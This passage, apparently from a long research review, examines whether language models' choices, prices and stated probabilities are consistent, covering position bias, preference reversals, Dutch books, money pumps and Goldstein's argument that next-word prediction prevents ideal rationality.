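The completeness score measures only whether the model gives a valid answer, not whether it can rank the options.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models respond consistently to returns and risks but are sensitive to features that should be irrelevant. They calculated the monotonicity, transitivity and continuity scores after averaging over both orders of the options, which removed most of the effect of position. They also checked how often the seven open-weight models chose by position alone, picking the same position in both orders. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened 14% of the time when a higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% of the time when the two portfolios had about the same estimated utility.

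An arbitrary choice between two equally good portfolios costs nothing. When the portfolios differ, we can express the advantage of coming first as an annual return by dividing the estimated bonus for coming first by the estimated weight on expected return. This advantage was about 2 percentage points for Qwen 3 14B and roughly 3 to 4.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on which portfolios the researchers used. Llama 3.1 8B nevertheless had the best reflexivity score of all 12 models (0.836), while Qwen 3 14B had a score of 0.001. Llama's reflexivity score was high because the scores it assigned hardly responded to anything, including returns.

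The same problem affects the independence test. For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means that adding the unwanted portfolio changed the relative odds by a factor of about 15. This could turn a 67% preference for A into an 88% preference for B, but it could also turn odds of 1,000 to 1 into 15,000 to 1, which would hardly ever affect the choice. Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk preference but with increasingly large gaps between the scores. The independence score fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496. A model can therefore get a low independence score because it is decisive, not because its ranking is unstable.

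Counting changed choices avoids this problem. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, a page of software documentation, describes such a test on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In one case, the model chose to give a job applicant a phone interview rather than put the application on hold. When it could also reject the applicant, it chose to put the application on hold. People often favor the middle option too. The model made 15 such reversals in the job-screening task, but only 2 when sorting technical alerts.

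Rewording the instructions had larger effects on some models than the transitivity scores suggest. Buchanan and Foster gave the open-weight models the same portfolios in two other formats, one of them a compact table. They estimated each model's risk aversion with the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. For Ministral 3 8B, β was 0.0114 with the original wording and 0.0043 with the table. Consider a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%. The estimates imply that Ministral would pick the safer portfolio about 62% of the time with the original wording, but only 47% of the time with the table. For Llama 3.1 8B, β differed by a factor of 60 between the same two formats. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model, had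 almost the same β in both.

As in the budget experiments, a model can therefore be consistent under each wording and still contradict itself between them.

Written reasoning increased the effect of position in all four small models that Buchanan and Foster tested with it, and in one the effect switched to favouring the second option. The effect also grew when measured in expected return, so the increase was not just because of larger gaps between scores. Tak et al. and Ajayi et al. found that reasoning usually made choices more consistent, but they mostly tested models trained to reason. Asking an older model to write out its reasoning before choosing may not have the same benefit.

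Training against these failures worked much better. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula with a chosen value of β, and penalised it for favouring a position or responding to an unwanted option. Its reflexivity score rose to about 0.99, and its estimated β was close to the target on portfolios outside its training data. However, the researchers knew which failures to penalise and tested for the same ones afterwards.

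### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found this pattern in people in 1971. Their subjects often chose a gamble with a high chance of a moderate prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. One explanation is that people focus more on the chance of winning when they choose and more on the size of the prize when they name a price.

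Suppose the safer gamble is an 80% chance of $12 and the long shot is a 30% chance of $32. Both are worth $9.60 on average. A model chooses the safer gamble, but prices it at $9 and the long shot at $11. A trader who owns both gambles can then make a profit without anyone playing them:

1. The trader sells the long shot to the model for $11.
2. The trader offers the safer gamble in exchange for the long shot. The model prefers the safer gamble, so it accepts.
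3. The trader buys the safer gamble from the model for $9.

The trader owns both gambles again and has gained $2 from the model. If the model's answers stay the same, the trader can repeat this.

The prices also imply a preference cycle. The model priced the long shot at $11 and the safer gamble at $9, so it should prefer the long shot to $10 and $10 to the safer gamble. Yet it prefers the safer gamble to the long shot. This assumes that the prices predict how the model would choose between $10 and each gamble. If it would take the $10 instead of the long shot, its choices contain no cycle and its stated price for the long shot was too high. The trader could still profit, but only if the model would pay that price.

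### A test on four recent models

A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash for this pattern. It used 28 pairs of gambles, some with nearly equal average payoffs and some in which one gamble was modestly better. Eight further pairs, in which one gamble was clearly better, were included to check that the models could compare gambles at all.

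For each pair of gambles, the experimenter asked the model which one it preferred and what price it would sell each one for. The experimenter asked each of these three questions ten times, in separate sessions. The experiment used each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, and three prompt formats. The main format gave chances as decimals, the second gave them as fractions, and the third described the gambles as the model's property. With four models and 36 pairs, this came to 25,920 calls.

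Let p be the share of choices in which the model picked the safer gamble, and q the probability that it priced the safer gamble higher, with ties counting as half. If we pair choices and prices at random, the inconsistency rate is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

The first term is the probability of the pattern that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, and the second is the probability of the opposite pattern. Suppose the model picks the safer gamble in 80% of sessions. It prices the safer gamble higher 30% of the time and the long shot higher 60% of the time, and the prices tie in the remaining 10%. Then p = 0.8 and, counting half the ties, q = 0.35, so the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

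Some of this disagreement could come from the random pairing. The experiment therefore also included a lower bound on the disagreement, which is the difference between p and q. In the example it is 0.45, because even the most favourable pairing would leave 45% of the choices in conflict with the prices.

| Measure | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
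| Chose the safer gamble, priced the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safer gamble higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

*Average results for the four models with chances given as decimals.*

The classic human pattern of inconsistency was over four times as common as its opposite, with either reasoning setting. Coin flips would give an inconsistency rate of 50%, with the two patterns equally common. The models rarely made mistakes when one gamble was clearly better.

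More reasoning lowered the inconsistency rate in all four models, most in Claude Opus 4.7 and least in GPT-5.5. However, much of the improvement came from answers becoming less random. The average rate fell by 17.7 percentage points, but the lower bound fell by only 7.1. At the highest reasoning setting, the models still disagreed with their own prices almost as often as the lower bound required.

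### Ties, noise and the price a model would pay

These rates don't show how much money a trader could make, partly because of how the experiment treated ties. It counted two prices as tied if they were within 25 cents of each other. Suppose a model prices both gambles at their average payoff of $9.60 and always chooses the safer one. Then p = 1 and q = 0.5, so the inconsistency rate and the lower bound are both 50%. But the prices are equal, so the trader earns nothing from buying one gamble and selling the other.

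Recent models tend to choose the safer option when average payoffs are equal. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose a gamble over a sure option 99.2% of the time when the gamble was better on average, and 2.6% of the time when it was worse. When the two were equal on average, it gambled 27.8% of the time. Breaking ties this way could account for some of the measured reversals. Counting only pairs with clearly different prices would show how many reversals remain.

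Another possible explanation is that the models have stable preferences but state them with random errors. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that choices and prices can then disagree if one is noisier than the other. Suppose a model prefers the safer gamble. It might choose that gamble 95% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time, because its prices vary more. The lower bound would be 35%, about the same as the average with the lowest reasoning setting, even though the model's preference never changed.

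If a model has stable preferences and its errors are equally likely to go in either direction, it must still choose its preferred gamble at least half the time and price it higher at least half the time. So p and q must be on the same side of one half. In the worked example they were 0.8 and 0.35, which are on opposite sides, so stable preferences with such errors cannot produce them. Counting the pairs that break this rule would be a better test of stable preferences than the average lower bound. Language models suit this test well because they can answer the same question hundreds of times, whereas experiments on people rarely collect enough answers from each person.

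The evidence on people has the same weakness. O'Donoghue and colleagues re-examined 323 earlier experiments and found that, even under their strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the results were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. In newer data that linked each person's choices to the prices that person named, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of results. But people were more cautious when choosing in only about half of the groups, and more cautious when naming prices in the rest.

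The reversal experiment on language models also collected only selling prices, but in the trader's first step the model has to buy. Many people ask for more to give up an item than they would pay to get it. If a model would sell the long shot for no less than $11 but pay only $8 for it, the trader would lose $1 by selling the long shot for $8 and later buying the safer gamble for $9. To measure exploitability, an experimenter would need to ask for buying prices as well, and then offer the trades.

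## Guaranteed losses from stated probabilities

A model's probabilities can serve as prices, just as its valuations of gambles did in the preference reversal example. If a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60%, it should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Suppose that in another session it puts the chance of no rain at 50%, so it should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain. A trader can sell it both tickets for $1.10 and will pay out exactly $1, whatever the weather. The two bets form a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the model a loss, in this case 10 cents.

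### De Finetti's theorem

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that, for any finite list of events, no Dutch book is possible if and only if some probability distribution over the outcomes agrees with every stated probability. Stated probabilities that meet this condition are called coherent.

No trader can guarantee a profit by betting at coherent probabilities. Every bet priced at those probabilities has an average profit of zero under the distribution they come from, but a trader who made money in every outcome would have an average profit above zero.

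The other direction has a geometric explanation. On a graph with the chance of rain on one axis and the chance of no rain on the other, the coherent pairs lie on the line where the two sum to 1, and the point (0.6, 0.5) lies off it. With more events, the coherent lists of probabilities form a solid shape with flat sides. For any point outside this shape, some flat surface separates the point from the shape. The coefficients in the equation of that surface are the stakes of a Dutch book.

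### The largest sure profit

To measure incoherence, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate the most that a trader could be certain of winning per unit staked. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The trader chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, with negative stakes for bets against it. The measure is

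the maximum over b of the minimum over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The minimum is the trader's profit in the worst outcome. The limit on total stakes stops the trader from multiplying that profit by making every bet larger. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

One example concerns a stock's return the next day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should sum to the third, but they sum to 0.7833.

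The trader buys one third of a unit on each narrow range, for (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 ≈ 0.2611, and sells the model one third of a unit on the wide range, for 0.8167/3 ≈ 0.2722. If the return is between −1 and 1, the trader collects a third on one of the narrow ranges and pays out a third on the wide one. Otherwise none of the bets pays, and the trader keeps about 0.0111 in either case.

The same number measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from coherence. Raising the two lower probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them coherent, and any other correction changes at least one probability by at least that much. The guaranteed loss equals this distance for any list of events.

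### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar sampled 100 stock-days, each pairing one stock with one date between August and December 2025. For each, they gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1, and asked about all 14 events made up of one, two or three of these ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. The study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models. About 95% of the answers came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that they used for most of their variations.

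GPT-OSS-120B also had the lowest mean profit, at 0.002 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding cannot explain these profits, because the models gave probabilities to four decimal places. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest mean profit, at 0.199, and even the best repair of its probabilities would change at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average.

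The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Accuracy varied much less than coherence, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

Some of that correlation is automatic, because repairing the three probabilities in the example lowers their total squared error by about 0.0004 whatever the stock does. This reduction grows with the square of the repair's size, so it is negligible for GPT-OSS-120B but could matter for the least coherent models.

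More capable models were not always more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much newer and more capable. This is evidence against a simple version of the coherence argument, but it comes from only one narrow task. The models also ran with their providers' default reasoning settings, which may have given some models less time to reason.

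### Links between events

The profit rose when questions covered two stocks or several days. When Andrews and Sarkar added events such as "both stocks fall within this range" to questions about each stock separately, the mean profit rose by 0.0024. But adding events can never lower this measure, because the trader can ignore the extra bets.

They therefore also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were logically related. Every set had the four ranges for one stock and four joint events. In the linked sets, the joint events together made up one range, divided by what the other stock did, so their probabilities had to sum to the probability of that range. In the dispersed sets, each joint event belonged to a different range, which allows more combinations of probabilities to be coherent. The mean profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021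 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

### What happens when the questions share a session

Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the profit. Asking about an event and its complement together also lowered the profit, but pairing events with looser logical ties raised it.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about future events, such as a film's rating. They tested three models on 30 sets of related questions. In separate conversations, which a trader would naturally use, the models' answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the sets for almost every model and type of check. In a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set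 of beliefs that persists between conversations.

Averaging repeated answers helped only a little. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so there was little randomness to remove. Sampling was not the main cause of incoherence here, although the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that models that sample their answers cannot be perfectly coherent.

### A phone battery at 70%

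Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a mention that the user had drunk coffee or had a phone battery at 70%, could raise the profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a user who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%.

A small shift towards 70% is enough to do this. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event a probability of 0.16 and its complement 0.84. If the remark moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.70, the answers become 0.214 and 0.826, which sum to 1.04. A trader who sells the model half a unit on each gains 0.02, ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual average.

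Whether a model should ignore the user's gut feeling is debatable. Within one session, the model might reasonably treat it as weak evidence, because only someone who sees both sessions would know that the user gave the same guess for an event and its opposite. A phone's battery level is not evidence about the event at all, so the model has no good reason to let it change the probability.

Relevant information did not always help either. Adding the company's name raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it more. Supplying the share of past returns in each range lowered the profit. Telling the model to work out those shares itself and then apply its judgement raised it, perhaps because its judgement varied between questions.

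### Arbitrage between related forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) contains an earlier, partial form of this test. It applies ten separate checks to small groups of forecasts. One checks that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1, and another checks that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B).

The trader bets against a market maker that changes its prices as the trader buys and sells. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns the trader log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 for one wording of a question and 0.4 for another. The trader moves both prices to 0.555 and gains about 0.095 in total whether or not the event happens.

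For an event with probability p and a negation with probability q, the largest sure profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Paleka and colleagues' measure treats errors near 0 and 1 as more serious. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1, and 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both pairs are off from 1 by 0.1. The linear program, which fixes prices and limits the total stake, gives both pairs a score of 0.05. Their measure gives the first pair 0.01 and the second 0.057.

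The linear program can also detect conflicts that only appear across a whole set of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three events a 50% chance and says that no two of them can happen together. The forecasts for any two events pass the checks, but the three probabilities sum to 1.5, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot sum to more than 1. A trader can sell the forecaster a bet on each event that pays $1 if it happens, for 50 cents each, and buy a bet on each pair that pays $1 if both happen, at a price of zero. The trader then gains at least 50 cents whichever events happen.

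Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit was at least 0.01, which is the profit from stated probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the checks that reworded a question. Its lowest failure rate was 24%, for the check on two events both happening. GPT-4o wrote the related questions and another model call screened them, but some may not have had exactly the intended logical link. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by building every event from the same four ranges.

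The arbitrage scores also correlated with accuracy, at 0.62 and 0.49 on two sets of questions. The check on conditional probabilities had the highest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other, so a single check can be a poor predictor of accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the trader's prices. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to make them, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A repair is guaranteed to improve only the total score across the related questions, so the forecast for the original question can still get worse.

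### Too much probability or too little

A trader also needs to know whether to buy or sell. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure in 60 scenarios, such as an exam. For 14 models, the two answers summed to more than 100%, by an average of 4 to 17 percentage points depending on the model, so a trader would sell these models both bets. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sums fell short of 100% by an average of 5 and 8 points respectively, so a trader would buy both bets from them.

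Cho and Koshiyama call it optimism when a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%, and pessimism when they add up to less. But the sum stays the same if success and failure swap places, so it cannot distinguish optimism from a tendency to overestimate whichever outcome the question mentions. The difference from 100% disappeared when the scenario stated the relevant frequency, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, because the models repeated that figure.

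### What this adds to tests of preference

An agent can rank its options consistently and still have incoherent probabilities. GARP cannot detect this, since it tests only whether purchases fit some utility function. A Dutch book also requires weaker assumptions about what the agent wants. An agent that accepts the bets loses money in every outcome, so accepting them is a dominated strategy as long as the agent prefers more money to less.

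The test also works on forecasts that nobody can check yet. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead, and found mean profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

Andrews also points out that a model might have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences but fail to combine them. He proposes also testing whether a model's investments fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, based on a theorem by Echenique and Saito.

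### Would the model accept the bets?

The models made no actual trades in any of these experiments. The researchers assumed that a model would buy or sell any bet at its stated probability, but a cautious agent would want a margin. If it demands an extra 1 cent for every $1 bet, the trader's profit falls by 0.01 per unit staked. A margin of about a fifth of a cent would therefore eliminate GPT-OSS-120B's average loss, while Mistral Small 3.2 would need a margin of 20 cents.

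Some evidence suggests that strong models act on the probabilities they state. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one session and for a decision about the same patient in another. The decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out, but the gap was small for the strongest models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' choices to accept or decline contracts were roughly consistent with their own stated chances of success.

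*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) presented the same decision as a bet, as an explicit probability cutoff, and as a choice between two kinds of error with different penalties. For example, a bet that wins 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking if the event's probability is above one third, so the matching cutoff is one third. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet, which would make them harder to exploit than their probabilities suggest. The strongest models mostly acted the same way in all three versions. But a model that takes one favourable bet might still refuse a set of bets if it could recognise that together they lose money.

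### Coherent forecasts can be worthless

A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. One who always answers 50% passes some of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including negation and rewording, but fails Andrews and Sarkar's test because the probabilities of the four ranges would add up to 200%.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found signs of this problem in small Qwen2.5 models. The median sure profit within a single question format fell from 0.024 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the larger model's answers were close to 0 or 1 on most questions, so Dragonevskiy attributes part of its apparent coherence to overconfidence. The larger model was also easier to exploit across formats than within one. A trader who bet on the same statement in a Russian yes-or-no question and an English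 true-or-false question could gain 0.064 per unit on average.

According to Matta, Naphade and Zou in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, common ways of estimating a model's confidence can look well calibrated and still be incoherent. Estimates are well calibrated when, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

### The score depends on the questions

Dragonevskiy classifies traders by how many statements they can bet on at once. A trader who can bet on two can exploit inconsistent probabilities for an event and its negation, but exploiting the conflict between the stock ranges requires bets on three. The largest sure profit never falls as this limit rises. Checking every combination is computationally hard in general, so neither a researcher nor a trader can expect to find every Dutch book in a large set of statements.

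The four stock ranges are simple enough to check completely, but a low score on them is weak evidence about how a model would score on other subjects. Even with the same 14 kinds of event, GPT-OSS-120B's mean profit was more than three times as high for returns years ahead as for next-day returns.

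## Trades that leave a model worse off

The forecasting experiments involved no real bets, and most research on preference cycles involves no real trades. A trader can turn inconsistent answers into a money pump only if the model keeps accepting a series of offers.

### What a trader needs

A model that always picks C over A might still refuse to pay $1 for the swap. Forced-choice experiments, such as the one by Ajayi and colleagues, involve no prices, so they can't show how much a model would pay to get what it prefers. Suppose it would pay up to 5 cents for each swap in a three-item cycle. A trader who charges 4 cents per swap needs 25 swaps to make a dollar, which may not cover the cost of running the model.

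A money pump also works only if the model keeps the same preferences as it loses money. An agent with $20 left may refuse a swap that it accepted when it had $1,000, and expected utility theory allows this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* addresses this problem in a test of whether models accept contracts. The researchers grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time of each offer. Within each group, they looked for an estimated chance of success above which the model accepted and below which it declined, and counted how many decisions fit this cutoff. A similar analysis of a money pump could find the balance at which a model stops paying.

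An agent that looks ahead can escape the simplest money pump even if its preferences form a cycle. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It owns A and knows that the trader will offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B, at $1 each. If it accepted B in the second trade, it would then pay to swap B for A, and it prefers C to A. So it makes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C, having paid $1 for a swap it wanted. The simple pump works only on an agent that considers each offer by itself, but philosophers have designed more elaborate sequences that exploit agents that plan ahead.

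If each offer comes in a new session, a language model has to decide without remembering its earlier trades. In a single session, it may notice that it is about to buy back something it has just sold, so a trader trying to exploit it would prefer many sessions. But the software that keeps the model's balance between sessions could also record its past trades. A rule against paying to return to an earlier holding would stop the money pump (a repeated cycle of trades that loses the model money) without changing any of the model's preferences.

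### Few tests with offers in sequence

Very few researchers seem to have tested whether trades can leave a language model worse off. The most relevant study is *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, which Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper presented in 2025 at a conference on human and artificial rationality. According to Andrews, they observe that a trader can directly exploit language models, using Dutch books against incoherent probabilities and money pumps against intransitive preferences. They also reduce the inconsistencies by post-processing the model's outputs.

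A repair of this kind might collect a model's answers about three items, find that they form a cycle, and reverse the answer the model was least sure of. This would not make the model itself more consistent, so it would protect the model's owner only if every offer went through the correcting software.

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a test of what a model does when it learns that its preferences form a cycle. The experimenter gives the model a problem with a clear objective and several resources, then asks whether it would rather have a unit of one resource or a unit of another. Every pair is presented in both orders, which makes 20 questions for five resources. A program then draws an arrow between resources for each preference and finds all the cycles. Finally, the experimenter asks the model whether it wants to change its preferences to remove a particular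 cycle. The test measures the number of cycles and the share of them that the model says it wants to remove.

This test involves no trades, but it addresses whether a model would object to a money pump if it noticed one. A model that rejects every loop may well stop paying once someone points out the pattern. But a trader has no reason to point it out, and a model's promise in one session to change a preference has no effect on the next session.

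### Why Goldstein thinks exploitation is unavoidable

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that making language models larger cannot solve the problem, because it lies in how they produce answers. A model that predicts the next word gives an answer because it is a likely continuation of the text, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility chooses an action for its value, averaged over everything that might happen. Goldstein's examples show how a likely continuation can differ from the action such an agent would choose.

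Suppose a model is unsure which of three hypotheses about two events is right. The events, A and B, cannot both happen.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

*Goldstein's example of a model that is uncertain about probabilities.*

At a temperature of 0, the model outputs the most probable answer to each question. It outputs 30% for A and 40% for B, as the first hypothesis implies. For "A or B" it outputs 30%, because that is the chance under both of the other hypotheses, which have a combined weight of 0.6. The three answers are incoherent even though each hypothesis is coherent, since "A or B" can't be less likely than B.

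Goldstein imagines a casino game in which the model sets prices for bets that pay $100 on two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model buys a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 whatever happens, because if either event occurs, it owes the casino the $100 it collects. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and give coherent probabilities of 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B".

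His money pump works in the same way. The model's answers reflect four rankings of three options, with different probabilities:

- A, B, C: 0.4
- B, C, A: 0.2
- C, A, B: 0.2
- C, B, A: 0.2

Adding up the rankings that support each choice gives

P(A over B) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

P(B over C) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

P(C over A) = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6.

At a temperature of 0, the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time, although none of the rankings contains a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in 1785 for majority votes among people with consistent rankings.

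Goldstein then supposes that a trader asks whether the model would pay a small price for each swap. The model always answers yes if those answers have the same probabilities, but that is a further assumption. A model split 60 to 40 between two options may have only a very weak preference between them, and might answer a question about paying quite differently.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

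Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model would have semantic coherence, which means its probabilities for answers depend on what the questions mean. For example, the probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" should equal the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?". Real models don't always meet this condition. Researchers found that a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could fail to answer who the first woman in space was. Goldstein notes that this problem was less common in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.

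A model without semantic coherence can be open to Dutch books for a simpler reason. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) gives the example of a language with only four sentences: p, not-p, q, and "p or not-p". A model assigns p and q a probability of one quarter each and not-p zero. If the four probabilities sum to one, "p or not-p" gets only one half, although it must be true. Anyone who bet at those odds would accept 50 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay $1. Goldstein's argument applies even to a model that understands how the sentences are related.

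He also assumes that the model remains uncertain about probabilities and preferences. He considers two ways a model could avoid exploitation by giving up one of these assumptions.

One way is to give up some semantic coherence. The model could answer the questions about A and B and about B and C as before, and adjust its answer about A and C to fit. In the example, it would have to raise the probability of picking A over C from 0.4 to just above 0.5. Goldstein objects that such adjustments would make the model worse at predicting text, because its probabilities would no longer match how often people give each answer. He doesn't say how much worse, and the difference may be small if the model only has to adjust a few close comparisons.

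The other way is for the model to become almost certain of its answers. A forecaster could average the three hypotheses internally and then put nearly all its probability on "21%". Goldstein replies that training discourages extreme predictions, and that text about probabilities and preferences is as varied as any other text.

That reply is less convincing for current models, because developers also train them with rewards for good answers. Goldstein considers such training irrelevant, since the software still chooses words according to the model's probabilities. But the training can concentrate those probabilities on one answer. In the experiment by Andrews and Sarkar, GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its forecasts and was still slightly incoherent, so near-certainty evidently doesn't remove every cause of incoherence.

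### When different rankings produce no cycle

If one ranking has a probability above 0.5, Goldstein's cycle cannot occur at a temperature of 0. Suppose the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.55. Then the model picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each with a probability of at least 0.55. The same holds for any number of options.

Even if no ranking holds half of the probability, there may be no cycle. Suppose the rankings and their probabilities are

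- A, B, C: 0.4
- A, C, B: 0.3
- B, A, C: 0.3

The model now picks A over B with probability 0.7, B over C with probability 0.7, and A over C every time. Its ranking is uncertain, but its most probable choices are transitive.

A cycle needs disagreement of a particular kind. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each support two of the three choices in the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A. The other three possible rankings support one each. If x is the total probability of ABC, BCA and CAB, then

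P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) = 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x.

For the choices to form a cycle, all three probabilities must be above one half, so x must be above one half too. Since x cannot exceed 1, the three probabilities sum to at most 2. At least one of them is therefore no higher than two thirds, so a model with semantic coherence cannot strongly prefer one option in every choice in a cycle.

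Voting theorists have calculated that such cycles would occur in one case in 16 if every way of dividing the probability among the six rankings were equally likely. At that rate, a trader who could search thousands of options would find plenty of cycles. But a model's rankings of real options probably agree much more than random ones do, since most of them will put more money above less. Goldstein says that how often cycles occur depends on whether the model's uncertainty is confined to rankings that largely agree.

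The experiment by Song and colleagues partly tests Goldstein's argument. His distribution over rankings is an example of the mixture model of transitive preferences, and his cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity. Only one of the experiment's 300 tests of that condition gave substantial evidence of a violation. Some of the models may have ignored the gambles, and other options could still produce cycles. But if cycles were as common as Goldstein's account suggests, more of them should have appeared.

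Later training may also make such cycles less common. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that a base model is a superposition of many personas, and that later training selects among them. If each persona has its own ranking, Goldstein's example fits a base model reasonably well but a chat model less well. The evidence for this view comes from one base model, whose score is hard to compare with those of the other models.

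### The model or the session

Goldstein's argument applies to questions asked in separate sessions. In a single session, a model that has already picked A over B and B over C can pick A over C to stay consistent. Goldstein accepts that nothing in the architecture prevents a sufficiently capable model from being coherent in this way.

Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which exists only within one session. The model as a whole may have no consistent preferences, while each session develops its own. He compares this with resolute choice, a theory in which an agent sticks to a plan even when its later preferences favour something else. A person whose preferences form a cycle could avoid losing money by refusing to reverse earlier choices. It is unclear whether such a person has consistent preferences or merely acts consistently without them.

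A trader can profit from two sessions of the same model that have opposite preferences if one company pays for both. Suppose a company owns B and runs both sessions from one bank account. The agent in one session prefers A to B and pays the trader $1 to swap B for A. The agent in the other prefers B to A and pays $1 to swap back. The company has lost $2 and owns B again, although neither agent contradicted itself. The same could happen to a company with two human buyers who have different tastes.

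*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* raises a similar possibility for preference reversals. A model may use different ways of responding for different questions, each coherent by itself. The experiment could not distinguish this from other explanations.

A model could also have coherent beliefs and preferences inside its network that its answers don't express. Researchers have tried to read beliefs from a model's internal activity. Goldstein objects that internal representations don't count as beliefs unless they combine with desires to produce coherent action. Even if he is wrong, a trader deals only with the model's answers, so hidden coherence wouldn't stop the model from losing money.

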